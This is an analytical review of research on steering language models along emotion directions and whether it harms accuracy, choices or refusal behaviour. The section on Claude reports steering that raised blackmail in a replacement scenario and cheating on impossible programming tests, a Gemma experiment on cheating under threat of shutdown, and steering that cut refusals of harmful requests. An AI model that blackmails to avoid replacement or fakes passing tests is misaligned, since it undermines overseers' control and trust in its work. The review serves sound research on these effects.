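E-STEER includes a control that most steering studies lack, in which Sun and colleagues replaced the emotion features with randomly chosen ones on LogiQA. They measured variation as the gap between the best and worst accuracy divided by the average. Along the valence scale, the variation was 34.1% with the original features, 6.6% with half of them replaced and 3.4% with all replaced. Across all three scales, random features reduced the variation by 70.9%.

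This is good evidence that the direction matters, because the formula scales every push to the length of the hidden state, so random features should disturb it as much as emotion features do. However, some of the random features may barely affect logic puzzles, and the paper reports only one random selection on one dataset. The emotion features came from prompts that assigned the model an emotion, so they may partly encode an instruction to play a role.

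The comparison with random features gives stronger evidence that extreme settings reduce accuracy than that good settings improve it. The 34.1% variation must come mostly from accuracy falling at the bad settings, because the good settings are only a few per cent above neutral. Random features changed accuracy by 3.4%, as much as the average gain from the best valence setting.

Choosing the best setting after seeing the results also inflates the gains. Suppose a test has 500 questions and the true accuracy is 57.5% at every setting. Each score then has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the errors were independent, the best of six steered settings would beat neutral by about 2.8 points on average, even though steering had no effect. Using the same questions at every setting reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. The paper gives no confidence intervals for judging how much remains.

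Positive valence settings gave the best results in two checks. In gpt-oss-20B, accuracy on logic puzzles peaked at a valence of +3, rising from 54.5% to 57.1%. In the repeat with sampling on Qwen3 8B, the best settings were +3 and +6. This agreement makes pure chance less likely, but the gain in gpt-oss-20B was only 2.6 points, so a small benefit from positive valence is still only a possibility.

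A limit on answer length could explain part of the valence result. Sun and colleagues found that the model produced a readable answer before reaching the limit 33.1% more often with positive valence than with negative valence. Suppose the model solves 60% of the problems it finishes, whatever the steering. If it finishes 95% of all problems with positive steering and 70% with negative steering, and unfinished answers count as wrong, its accuracy will be 57% with positive steering and 42% with negative steering, purely because of how long it writes.

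At the extremes of arousal and dominance, the model finished more of its answers but got fewer right, so the length limit can't explain the drop in accuracy. The researchers suggest that the model stopped reasoning too early.

The researchers also built an agent, a system that plans, carries out steps with tools and chooses a final answer. The best settings raised its overall success by 16.0% for valence, 16.7% for arousal and 28.0% for dominance. The best valence was now −3, which the researchers attributed to the tasks being harder. That may be right, but if the best valence can be positive or negative depending on difficulty, the explanation needs a measure of difficulty fixed in advance. Steering had the least effect on the part of the agent that used tools.

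### What a sentiment vector costs in arithmetic

Several other studies steered models for different purposes and measured the loss of general ability as a side effect. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) tested whether steering reduces general ability more when a model's weights are stored with fewer bits. Its results for uncompressed models show how steering along a positive–negative sentiment direction affects arithmetic.

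Researchers used difference of means to extract a sentiment vector from Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For each model, they usually chose the steering strength that shifted the sentiment of its writing by half the maximum amount. They then steered the model at that strength while it solved 200 GSM8K problems, and repeated the procedure five times with new samples. Accuracy fell by an average of 2 to 5 points, depending on the model. Without steering, it was around 91% for Qwen, 86% for Llama and 54% for Mistral.

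The true drop in score at half effect was probably larger than reported. The researchers accepted a strength only if it lowered the score by less than 10 points, and otherwise moved down to 40% or 30% of the full effect. They had to do this in a minority of the Llama and Mistral runs, and the reported range leaves out the larger drops in those runs.

Bhandari and Wade give 90% confidence intervals only for the effect of compression. Across the three models, 8-bit weights changed the loss from steering by −1.0 points (−2.6 to +0.7). They give no interval for the 2 to 5 point loss itself. They also didn't steer with a random vector for comparison, so any vector of the same size might cause the same loss.

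They also found a scoring problem that could affect other studies. The program that read the model's final answers had missed some correct ones, and fixing it changed 1,644 scores. In one Llama run, steering had seemed to reduce accuracy too much at every strength, but only because the program missed correct answers. Steering towards an emotion changes how a model writes, so a scorer that depends on format can mark correct arithmetic wrong because the style changed.

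### What an emotional vector costs in general knowledge

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested a more clearly emotional vector in Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote moral dilemmas with and without vivid descriptions of suffering, such as terrified screams, and recorded the hidden state at the end of each prompt. The vector is a weighted average of the differences between the hidden states for the two versions, with more weight on dilemmas where the description made the model more willing to break a moral rule. They used the same method to make a "relational" vector, by replacing strangers with family or friends, and a "consequentialist" vector, by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule.

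The researchers added each vector at every token of one layer, then rescaled the hidden state to its original length. They tested the steered model on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. These are its accuracies in per cent:

| Strength | Emotional | Relational | Consequentialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 67.7 |
| −3 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 68.2 |
| −1 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 68.6 |
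| 0 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| +1 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| +3 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| +5 | 66.9 | 67.0 | 67.8 |

The study gives no confidence intervals for these scores. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so each score has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.8 points, and the margin is smaller for a difference between two scores on the same questions. The losses of 1.9 points at +5 and 3.0 at −5 are therefore probably real, but the differences between 0 and +2 are too small to interpret.

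The table gives no evidence that the harm is specific to emotion. The relational and emotional vectors did nearly the same amount of harm, although a threat to one's family may be emotional too. The two vectors could also differ in length, and the study includes no random vectors of matched length.

Steering also reduced accuracy unevenly across subjects. At +5, accuracy fell by 0.3 points on science and mathematics, from 59.3% to 59.0%, and by 3.5 points on the humanities. Many of the humanities questions are about moral scenarios, so they are related to the vector, which was extracted from moral dilemmas. At −5, accuracy on science and mathematics fell by 3.0 points, so steering in the negative direction is more likely to have caused a general loss of accuracy.

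Performance again fell at the extremes of steering strength on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. The emotional vector gave its best result at a non-zero strength, but this was less than one point better than no steering.

### Consistency, facts and robustness

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether emotion makes a model's choices less consistent. In one experiment, they told Qwen3 4B to maximize its money and offered it either $20 for certain or a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. The gamble is worth more on average when p is above 50%. As p rises in steps of five percentage points, a consistent model should switch from the certain $20 to the gamble only once.

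The full test covered four such rules of rational choice. The researchers added emotion vectors at layers 25 and 26, with strengths from 25 to 45, and averaged the results for anger, joy, sadness and fear. Steering lowered the score modestly, with larger drops at higher strengths. Telling the model to feel an emotion also lowered the score modestly.

Testing the model's consistency is somewhat like giving it a reasoning task. In two of the four tests, the prompt states the goal, so fear gives the model no good reason to switch back and forth. Tak and colleagues report 95% intervals for how emotions shift preferences, such as willingness to gamble, but preferences can shift without becoming inconsistent. They report no results with random vectors for the consistency test, so general damage to the model remains a possible explanation for the inconsistency.

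A model can also express an emotion strongly and still recall facts well. In *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), the intended emotion was recognizable in 69.8% of outputs with steering and 53.1% with prompting. Average accuracy on factual questions was 89.6% with steering and 90.1% with prompting, though it varied between emotions. The stronger expression therefore came with little loss of accuracy relative to prompting, but this comparison can't show whether both methods reduced accuracy.

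Steering towards pleasant emotions can also cause problems. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), which developed the steering procedure that Tak and colleagues used, tested emotionally steered models on a trustworthiness benchmark. Steering towards joy made robustness collapse, but only with some steering methods, so the result is better evidence about the methods than about joy.

### Why the dose matters

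Whether steering harms a task depends heavily on its strength, and the numbers that papers give for strength often aren't comparable. Many researchers add a vector of fixed length, whatever the length of the model's hidden states. Bhandari and Wade measured typical lengths at the layers they steered, and from these one can work out what a push of 5 would mean:

| Model | Length of hidden state | Push of 5, as a share of length |
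|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 267.1 | 1.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 403.3 | 1.2% |

A steering strength that is too high for Llama might have no noticeable effect on Gemma. Tak and colleagues also found that the best strengths differed between models, at 20 to 40 for Qwen3 4B, 80 to 100 for Qwen3 8B and 8 to 10 for Olmo 3 7B.

The amount of steering depends on how many tokens are steered, as well as on the strength. Bhandari and Wade normally steered only the last token at each step. On MMLU, where the model answers in a single step, accuracy then stayed flat at every strength. When they steered all the tokens, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They switched to GSM8K because the model writes out its working there, so every new token is steered.

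Steering only new tokens also leaves the hidden states of the numbers in the original problem unchanged, whereas an emotional rewrite changes them as the model reads the problem. The GSM8K losses are therefore evidence about steering the model while it writes its solution, and may not include harm done while it reads the question.

The number of layers steered also matters. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, steered a version of Llama 3 8B at all its layers and had 190 people rate the text. A strength of about 0.15, which means adding 15% of the average difference between emotions at each layer, made the target emotion stronger and kept the text comprehensible. If the additions all persisted, over 32 layers they could amount to almost five times that difference. The true total is probably smaller, since the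 vectors for different layers don't all point the same way.

Steering strength had a large effect on how much disgust and fear people perceived, but very little on how much surprise they perceived. Using the same strength for each emotion in an arithmetic experiment might therefore produce much larger changes in some emotions than in others.

### Steering compared with natural text

The most useful comparison for steering strength is the movement that emotional text itself produces in the model's activations. Sauter and Schirmer's vector allows this comparison because it is an average of such movements and they did not rescale it to a fixed length. A strength of 1 therefore moves the activations about as far along the emotional direction as a vivid description does.

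The total change that a description causes in the hidden state is larger. Between pairs of dilemmas, these changes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.20. If the changes are about equally long, their average is about 0.45 (√0.20) times as long as a typical change. The rest of each change varies between dilemmas and mostly cancels out in the average.

At a strength of 1, the model's MMLU accuracy was the same as without steering. It fell by more than a point only at +4, to 67.6%. Even though the researchers steered every token, it took about four times the natural movement along the direction to measurably harm this model's general knowledge. This is limited evidence against interference at everyday levels of emotion. The descriptions were short additions to a dilemma, whereas the rewrites in *TEMPER* are emotional throughout and may move hidden states further. The MMLU questions also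 have single-letter answers, so small errors have little chance to build up as they could over a long calculation.

For *TEMPER*, only the total movement of the model's state is known. If that movement is at right angles to the original state, the cosine distances that Dokme and colleagues measured correspond to pushes of 72% of the state's length for anger and 91% for fear and disgust. These pushes look very large, but we don't know how much of each lies along emotion directions.

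The same calculation gives a push of 29% for neutral paraphrases, yet padding, which is also neutral rewording, did little harm. Natural text can apparently move hidden states far without much harm, probably because the model has learned to handle the states that result. A steering vector of the same length may produce states that the model has not learned to handle.

The strength of the emotion seems to matter in natural text too. The researchers found larger losses from more intense rewriting, and the rewrites that caused errors scored higher on an emotion classifier than those that didn't (0.726 versus 0.691). The difference was small, but it appeared in all eighteen models.

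### When steering breaks the text

Strong steering can leave a model unable to write properly, in which case a wrong answer is not evidence of a specific effect on arithmetic. Choi and Weber steered Llama 3 70B towards joy or anger and asked it to write one sentence. Three people rated the sentences' coherence from 1 to 10, and the average was 8.45 for joy and 2.43 for anger. About 40% of the recognizable words in the angry sentences were expletives.

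In the simplest version of the experiment, the two steering vectors had equal length and opposite directions, but the scores were 8.68 and 2.47. The damage therefore depends on more than the vector's length, and a model that stays fluent under joyful steering may not stay fluent under angry steering.

Choi and Weber suggest that steering toward anger moves hidden states outside the region the model encounters in ordinary text. They tried to avoid this by going from joy to anger through neutral, but coherence was no better, at 2.40. They also suggest that training the model to be helpful and harmless may have changed how it represents negative emotions. Either way, a sharp fall in maths accuracy at this steering strength would be unsurprising, and would be weak evidence about how the model processes an angry customer's question.

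The damage can be subtler in a model that reasons before it answers. Tak and colleagues steered Qwen3 8B towards fear at a strength of 100, which was within the range they had found to work best, and asked it to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. In its written reasoning, the model kept returning to which option was worse, although the prompt hadn't asked that, and repeatedly restated the instruction to choose. It still ended with a valid answer, $100 today. A score based only on answers would count this as a preference for immediate money.

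*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) takes precautions that would also help in experiments on unrelated tasks. It sets the steering strength relative to the length of the model's hidden states, caps that strength, and compares the valence vector with random vectors of equal length. It studies what models choose to do, so it does not show how steering at the same strengths would affect arithmetic.

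### Removing emotion from an emotional problem

Steering a model along an emotion direction while it solves a calm problem can show that this shift can cause errors, but not that it causes the errors models make on emotional problems. To test this, researchers would have to give a model an emotional version of an unrelated task, remove the emotion component from its hidden states, and check whether accuracy recovers more than it does after a matched random change.

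No published study appears to have steered a model along an emotion direction during an unrelated task and measured its accuracy, though three come close. Khan and colleagues removed an emotion subspace and used energy-matched random subspaces as controls, but their task, classifying sentiment, was related to emotion. Dang and Ngo removed single emotion directions and looked for side effects on 50 general instructions, but they measured whether the answers changed, not whether they were correct. Dokme and colleagues used suitable problems and measured accuracy, but they removed the emotion by rewriting the text.

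The experiment needs little that these studies don't already provide. With invented numbers, its results might look like this:

| Problem | Change to hidden states | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | None | 80% |
| Emotional | None | 74% |
| Emotional | Emotion component lowered to its calm level | 78% |
| Emotional | Random change of the same size | 74% |
| Calm | Emotion component raised to its emotional level | 76% |

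Here, emotional wording lowers the score by six points, and the emotion component accounts for four of them. The last row is a steering experiment that uses a steering strength measured in natural text. Its score should drop by about four points if the component impairs performance independently of the wording. If lowering the component had made no difference, the six-point drop would more likely have come from the wording itself or from emotional information that the chosen directions missed.

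The hidden states for the two versions of the same problem determine the size of each change, so there is no need to try several strengths and report the best one.

The main practical difficulty is testing enough problems to detect a small change in accuracy. If the intervention changes whether the model is right on 10% of problems, counting changes in both directions, then with 200 problems the 95% margin on the difference in accuracy is about 4.4 points. A four-point recovery could therefore be chance. With all 5,400 pairs in *TEMPER*, the margin would be about 0.8 points, or somewhat more because each original problem appears six times.

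## Changed choices and damaged computation

A model steered along an emotion direction could compute worse, or it could compute as well as before and choose differently. Even a clear change in accuracy would not show which had happened. Similarly, a frightened inspector may declare more buildings unsafe than a calm one because fear has made the inspector worse at spotting cracks, or because the inspector sees the same cracks but needs fewer of them to close a building.

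### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, distinguishes these two possibilities. It models each judgement as a comparison between the strength of the evidence and a threshold. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the evidence separates unsafe buildings from safe ones. The decision criterion (c) measures how much evidence the inspector needs before saying "unsafe".

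Both come from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of unsafe buildings that the inspector calls unsafe, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of safe buildings that the inspector calls unsafe:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A positive c means the inspector is reluctant to say "unsafe".

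Suppose an inspector visits 100 unsafe and 100 safe buildings. The last two rows show two changes that lower accuracy equally, with rounded figures:

| | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 84 | 16 | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Stricter threshold | 50 | 2 | 74% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Poorer evidence | 74 | 26 | 74% | 1.3 | 0 |

The stricter inspector misses half the unsafe buildings but can still tell the two kinds apart as well as before.

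A change in c doesn't show whether the threshold moved, though, because adding the same amount to the evidence for every building changes H and F exactly as lowering the threshold does. An emotion vector that overlaps with a task readout would shift the evidence this way, since it adds a fixed amount to the reading whatever the input.

### Fear and building safety

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) applied this analysis to Qwen2.5-VL 7B as it judges earthquake damage from photographs. The model first writes a structured report on a building. It then reads the report alongside similar past cases and inspection rules, and labels the building green (safe to enter), yellow (restricted) or red (unsafe).

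The fear vector was the difference between the model's average hidden states for frightening and neutral photographs. Zhou first removed photographs of rubble, disasters and war, because a vector that represented collapsed buildings would affect the task for reasons unrelated to fear. This excluded 45% of the frightening photographs. Steering added half the fear vector at each of three layers, or about 7% of the hidden state's length.

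The test set had 37 unsafe buildings and 28 others. Zhou's rates correspond to these counts:

| Steering | Unsafe buildings labelled red | Others labelled red | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Towards fear | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Away from fear | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random vector of equal length | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The fear vector made the model much more likely to label a building red. The random vector had a far smaller effect, and a happiness vector added only one hit.

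The fall in sensitivity is much less certain. d′ can't be calculated when a rate is 0%, so Zhou used a standard correction that adds half a building to each count. If the unsteered model had made one false alarm instead of none, its d′ would have been 1.03, the same as with fear steering, but the criterion would still have shifted by about 1.3. The d′ of −0.11 for steering away from fear is even less informative, because if a model never answers "red", its answers can't show how well it tells buildings apart.

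Zhou also lowered the threshold without steering, by labelling red the 38 buildings that the unsteered model gave the highest probability of being unsafe. This produced 25 hits and 13 false alarms, compared with 28 hits and 10 false alarms for fear steering. By this comparison, steering did not reduce the model's sensitivity, but a difference of three buildings is too small to show that it helped.

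Steering the model only while it described the photographs produced 94% of the increase in hits. Steering only during the final choice, with the report and rules held fixed, added one hit, so the vector didn't simply make the word "unsafe" more likely.

This result also casts doubt on "a lower threshold" as the mechanism. Steered and unsteered reports agreed on the type of construction for only 27 of the 65 buildings, and caution alone doesn't explain why a model would describe a building's construction differently. About half the reports didn't follow the required format, which may explain some of the disagreement. The reports also described more severe damage with steering in either direction, although the final labels moved in opposite directions. Fear steering may have both changed the model's choice of label and damaged its description of the building.

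Zhou tested only one random control vector at this strength, although five more at double the strength also had small effects. The study also had no usable sadness vector for the building task, because every positive strength made the model call nearly all the test pictures sad. Without that comparison, the effect could come from unpleasantness in general instead of fear.

### Preferences, blackmail and cheating in Claude

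In Claude Sonnet 4.5, emotion vectors can change choices that have no correct answer. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

The researchers then steered Claude on the words that described half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its contests against a rival would win 77% of them with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" vector.

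Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well each vector's readings predicted Claude's preferences before steering. The readings for "blissful" and "hostile" predicted preferences about equally well across layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that strong steering may degrade Claude's perception of the input, so some of the preference shift could come from Claude losing track of the options. At a strength of 0.3, "blissful" steering led Claude to call defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". Claude still identified the activity but evaluated it differently. At 0.5, the strength that produced the shifts of 212 and 303 points, its description no longer mentioned fraud or the elderly.

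The experiments on blackmail and cheating used much weaker steering. In the blackmail scenario, an AI email assistant learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model because the final version recognized the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

Researchers measured cheating, known as reward hacking, on seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. One task asked for a function to add up a list of numbers within an unrealistic time limit.

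| Steering | Blackmail (strength 0.05) | Cheating on the list task (0.05) | Cheating on all seven tasks (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% | – |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% | about 70% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% | about 5% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% | about 10% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% | about 65% |

General damage can't easily explain these results, because reversing a vector reversed its effect. Unpleasantness alone can't explain them either, since steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail.

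None of these experiments measures task skill separately. An impossible programming task can't measure it, since even a perfect programmer could pass only by cheating. One transcript suggests that the skill survived steering. Under "desperate" steering, Claude noticed that most of the tests used evenly spaced numbers, for which a short formula gives the sum. It then wrote a function that checked at most ten numbers for even spacing before applying the formula. The function was dishonest but competent, and the transcript showed no obvious sign of desperation. Steering Claude at the same strength on solvable programming tasks would be a proper test of skill.

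Stronger steering seems to have damaged Claude's planning. The blackmail rate peaked when the researchers steered towards "angry" at a strength of 0.025, and fell at higher strengths. At 0.1, Claude revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. A lower blackmail rate therefore doesn't always mean that Claude behaved better.

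The researchers also measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased it, while steering away from them made Claude harsher. Steering towards "desperate" also made Claude harsher and had mixed effects on sycophancy.

Some of the sycophancy prompts have a correct answer. In one, a user believed their paintings predicted the future. Claude explained how coincidence and selective memory could create that impression when it was not steered, but with "loving" steering it suggested the user might have "extraordinary intuition". Claude may have become worse at recognizing a coincidence, or it may have recognized one and given a comforting answer anyway. Asking the steered model to label a mixture of true and false claims would help distinguish these explanations, because it would measure both hits and false alarms.

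### Refusal, agreement and political opinions

Whether to refuse a request is also a yes-or-no decision. Refusing a harmful request is a hit, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. Sun and colleagues found that 27 emotions form a loose circle in Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the model along its valence and arousal axes and measured both kinds of refusal.

Steering Llama toward lower arousal made it refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. At the strongest setting, refusals rose from 20% to 86% on OKTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Steering toward higher arousal had the opposite effect, and refusals of harmful requests on HarmBench fell from 87% to 5%. Random directions changed the rates by no more than 2 to 3 percentage points. Because refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose and fell together, the effect looks mainly like a change in Llama's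 threshold for refusing.

The largest figures are the least reliable because, at the strongest arousal settings, 29 to 71% of the output was the kind of abnormal text that excessive steering produces. At less than half that strength, less than 2% was abnormal.

This study did measure skill separately. Accuracy on competition mathematics stayed within 1% of its 39.2% baseline at strengths up to 0.10, and instruction-following stayed within 2% up to 0.20. But at 0.10, refusals on HarmBench changed by only about four points, from 86.5% to 82.5% or 90.0%. They fell to 59.5% at 0.30, a strength the mathematics result doesn't cover. The study therefore provides evidence only that arousal can slightly change Llama's choices while leaving its mathematics intact.

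Sun and colleagues explain the effect through what they call lexical mediation. Words typical of refusal, such as "can't", lie in a different part of the valence–arousal plane from words typical of compliance, such as "here" and "yes", so steering could directly make one set more likely. Raising arousal did shift the words' probabilities in this way, and projecting their output vectors onto the plane separated the two sets as expected.

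The researchers also froze the scores of 21 such words at their values for the start of the reply. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing 21 random words had no effect. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because random words usually have negligible scores and freezing them does nothing. Llama starts most refusals with "I", however, so freezing that word's high score keeps it likely at every later position, which could garble the reply.

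If lexical mediation is right, emotion steering should have the largest effects on tasks whose possible answers differ in emotional tone. Numbers differ much less in tone than "sure" and "can't", so steering should have little effect on arithmetic in this way. But lexical mediation can't explain every shift in criterion, because Zhou's fear vector had almost no effect when it acted only on the final choice of label.

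The same arousal axis affected how often Llama agreed with a user's stated opinion on multiple-choice questions. On a set of political questions, agreement fell from 78% to 61% with lower arousal and rose to 84% with higher arousal. Negative valence lowered it to 47%. If each question has two options, random answering would give about 50% agreement, so the 47% could be a sign of damage, but random answering can't explain the rise to 84%.

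Emotion vectors can also change a model's own political answers. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues gave steered models a German questionnaire that helps voters compare their views with the parties'. In Mistral 7B, pleasant emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left and unpleasant ones moved them to the right, but the ranking of the parties remained stable across 84 steered conditions. Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B had little room to show an effect, because their answers were fixed on 89% and 95% of the statements, respectively.

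A pleasant emotion might also just make a model more likely to agree. If agreeing were the left-leaning answer to most of the statements, this would look like a political shift. Reversing the wording of each statement would distinguish the two explanations.

### The same label in different models

Calm steering reduced cheating in Claude, but a small experiment on Gemma 2 2B seems to show the reverse. *Emotion steering moves cheat* describes a scenario in which the model has failed a programming test seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again. The model can cheat in a different way in each version. The post steered it along a combination of "calm" and "confident" vectors, with 50 attempts per condition:

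| Way to cheat | No steering | Away from calm and confident (0.15) | Towards (0.05) | Towards (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a setting to fake success | 26% | 4% | 31% | 44% |
| Copy a stored answer | 46% | 0% | 4% | 8% |
| Report success to a server | 56% | – | – | 43% |

This is weak evidence. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models. The rise from 26% to 44% is nine more attempts out of 50, with a 95% margin of error of about 18 points. Two judge models also agreed only moderately on which attempts were cheating, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

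The Gemma results also conflict less with the Claude results than they appear to. In the first version, steering Gemma towards "calm" alone produced cheating rates of 33% at a strength of 0.05 and 22% at 0.15. Neither is clearly different from the 26% without steering, so the rise to 44% seems to need the "confident" part. Similarly, when Claude was steered away from "nervous", it blackmailed more often, and its reasoning sounded confident and showed few moral reservations.

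In the second version, steering in either direction nearly eliminated cheating. That looks more like general disruption than an effect of calm or confidence.

The results for sycophancy conflict more clearly. Steering towards "calm" increased sycophancy in Claude, whereas lowering arousal reduced it in Llama. This could be because calm is pleasant as well as low in arousal, or because the tests were quite different. Claude replied freely to implausible beliefs, while Llama picked answers to opinion questions. Differences between the models themselves could also explain the conflict.

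Vectors with the same emotion label may have different effects in different models and experiments. The label describes the texts used to produce a vector, but the vector also captures whatever else those texts had in common. The best layer for steering also varies. The Gemma 2 experiment steered about 65% of the way through the model, close to the depth used for most of the Claude results, but van der Ben and colleagues found that valence was clearest early in one small model and late in another. Models also need different steering strengths. Qwen3 models needed about seven times the strength that Llama did for a comparable change in refusal rates.

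Even within Claude, "angry" can refer to two nearly perpendicular vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other person's. The story-based vectors used in the main steering experiments resemble the current speaker's set. When the researchers steered with the vector for "the other speaker is angry", Claude apologized. That vector was most similar to the current-speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile".

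When Claude answers an angry customer, the customer is the other speaker. Steering with the ordinary "angry" vector instead imitates an angry assistant, so its effect on arithmetic might be weak evidence of how an angry prompt affects it.

### When a changed choice is interference

An emotion can interfere with a task only if the task has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the emotion, but it can do so without reducing the model's sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell cases apart. For example, a building inspector who closes safe buildings because something unrelated frightened them is making errors, even if they can still see cracks as well as before.

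Claude's preferences among activities and Mistral's political opinions don't meet this definition, because questions about preferences and opinions have no correct answer that the emotion could disturb. The results show that later computation uses the vectors, which supports the second premise in the argument for interference, but they don't test the fourth.

Cheating is harder to classify. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's "desperate" reading rose as its attempts at an impossible task failed. The reading was therefore relevant, and a model could properly use it to stop and report that the tests were unreasonable. But desperation doesn't make a faked solution correct, so if it causes Claude to fake one, that choice is a kind of interference, even if Claude's programming ability is unchanged.

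Zhou's building task is the closest to an ordinary task with right answers, because whether a building is safe doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. Fear steering caused ten false alarms, but it also increased the number of correct decisions about whether a building should be rated red from 38 to 46 out of 65, because the unsteered model was so reluctant to say "unsafe". This would still be interference, since the definition includes helpful effects. The best threshold for calling a building unsafe depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous building compared with closing a safe one, and the fear vector contains no information about either.

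The main doubt is that the vector may represent danger rather than fear, as with the large dose of Tylenol. If so, steering gave the model false evidence about the building, and the result shows how the model responds to apparent danger, which can be explained without emotion.

Researchers could apply the same analysis to arithmetic by asking a model to check answers instead of producing them. They could present the calm and disgusted versions of the Elvis problem, sometimes with the correct answer of 54 miles and sometimes with 234, and ask whether the answer is right. If disgust made the model reject both answers more often, its criterion for accepting an answer would have shifted. If the model accepted 234 more often and 54 less often, its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones would have fallen.
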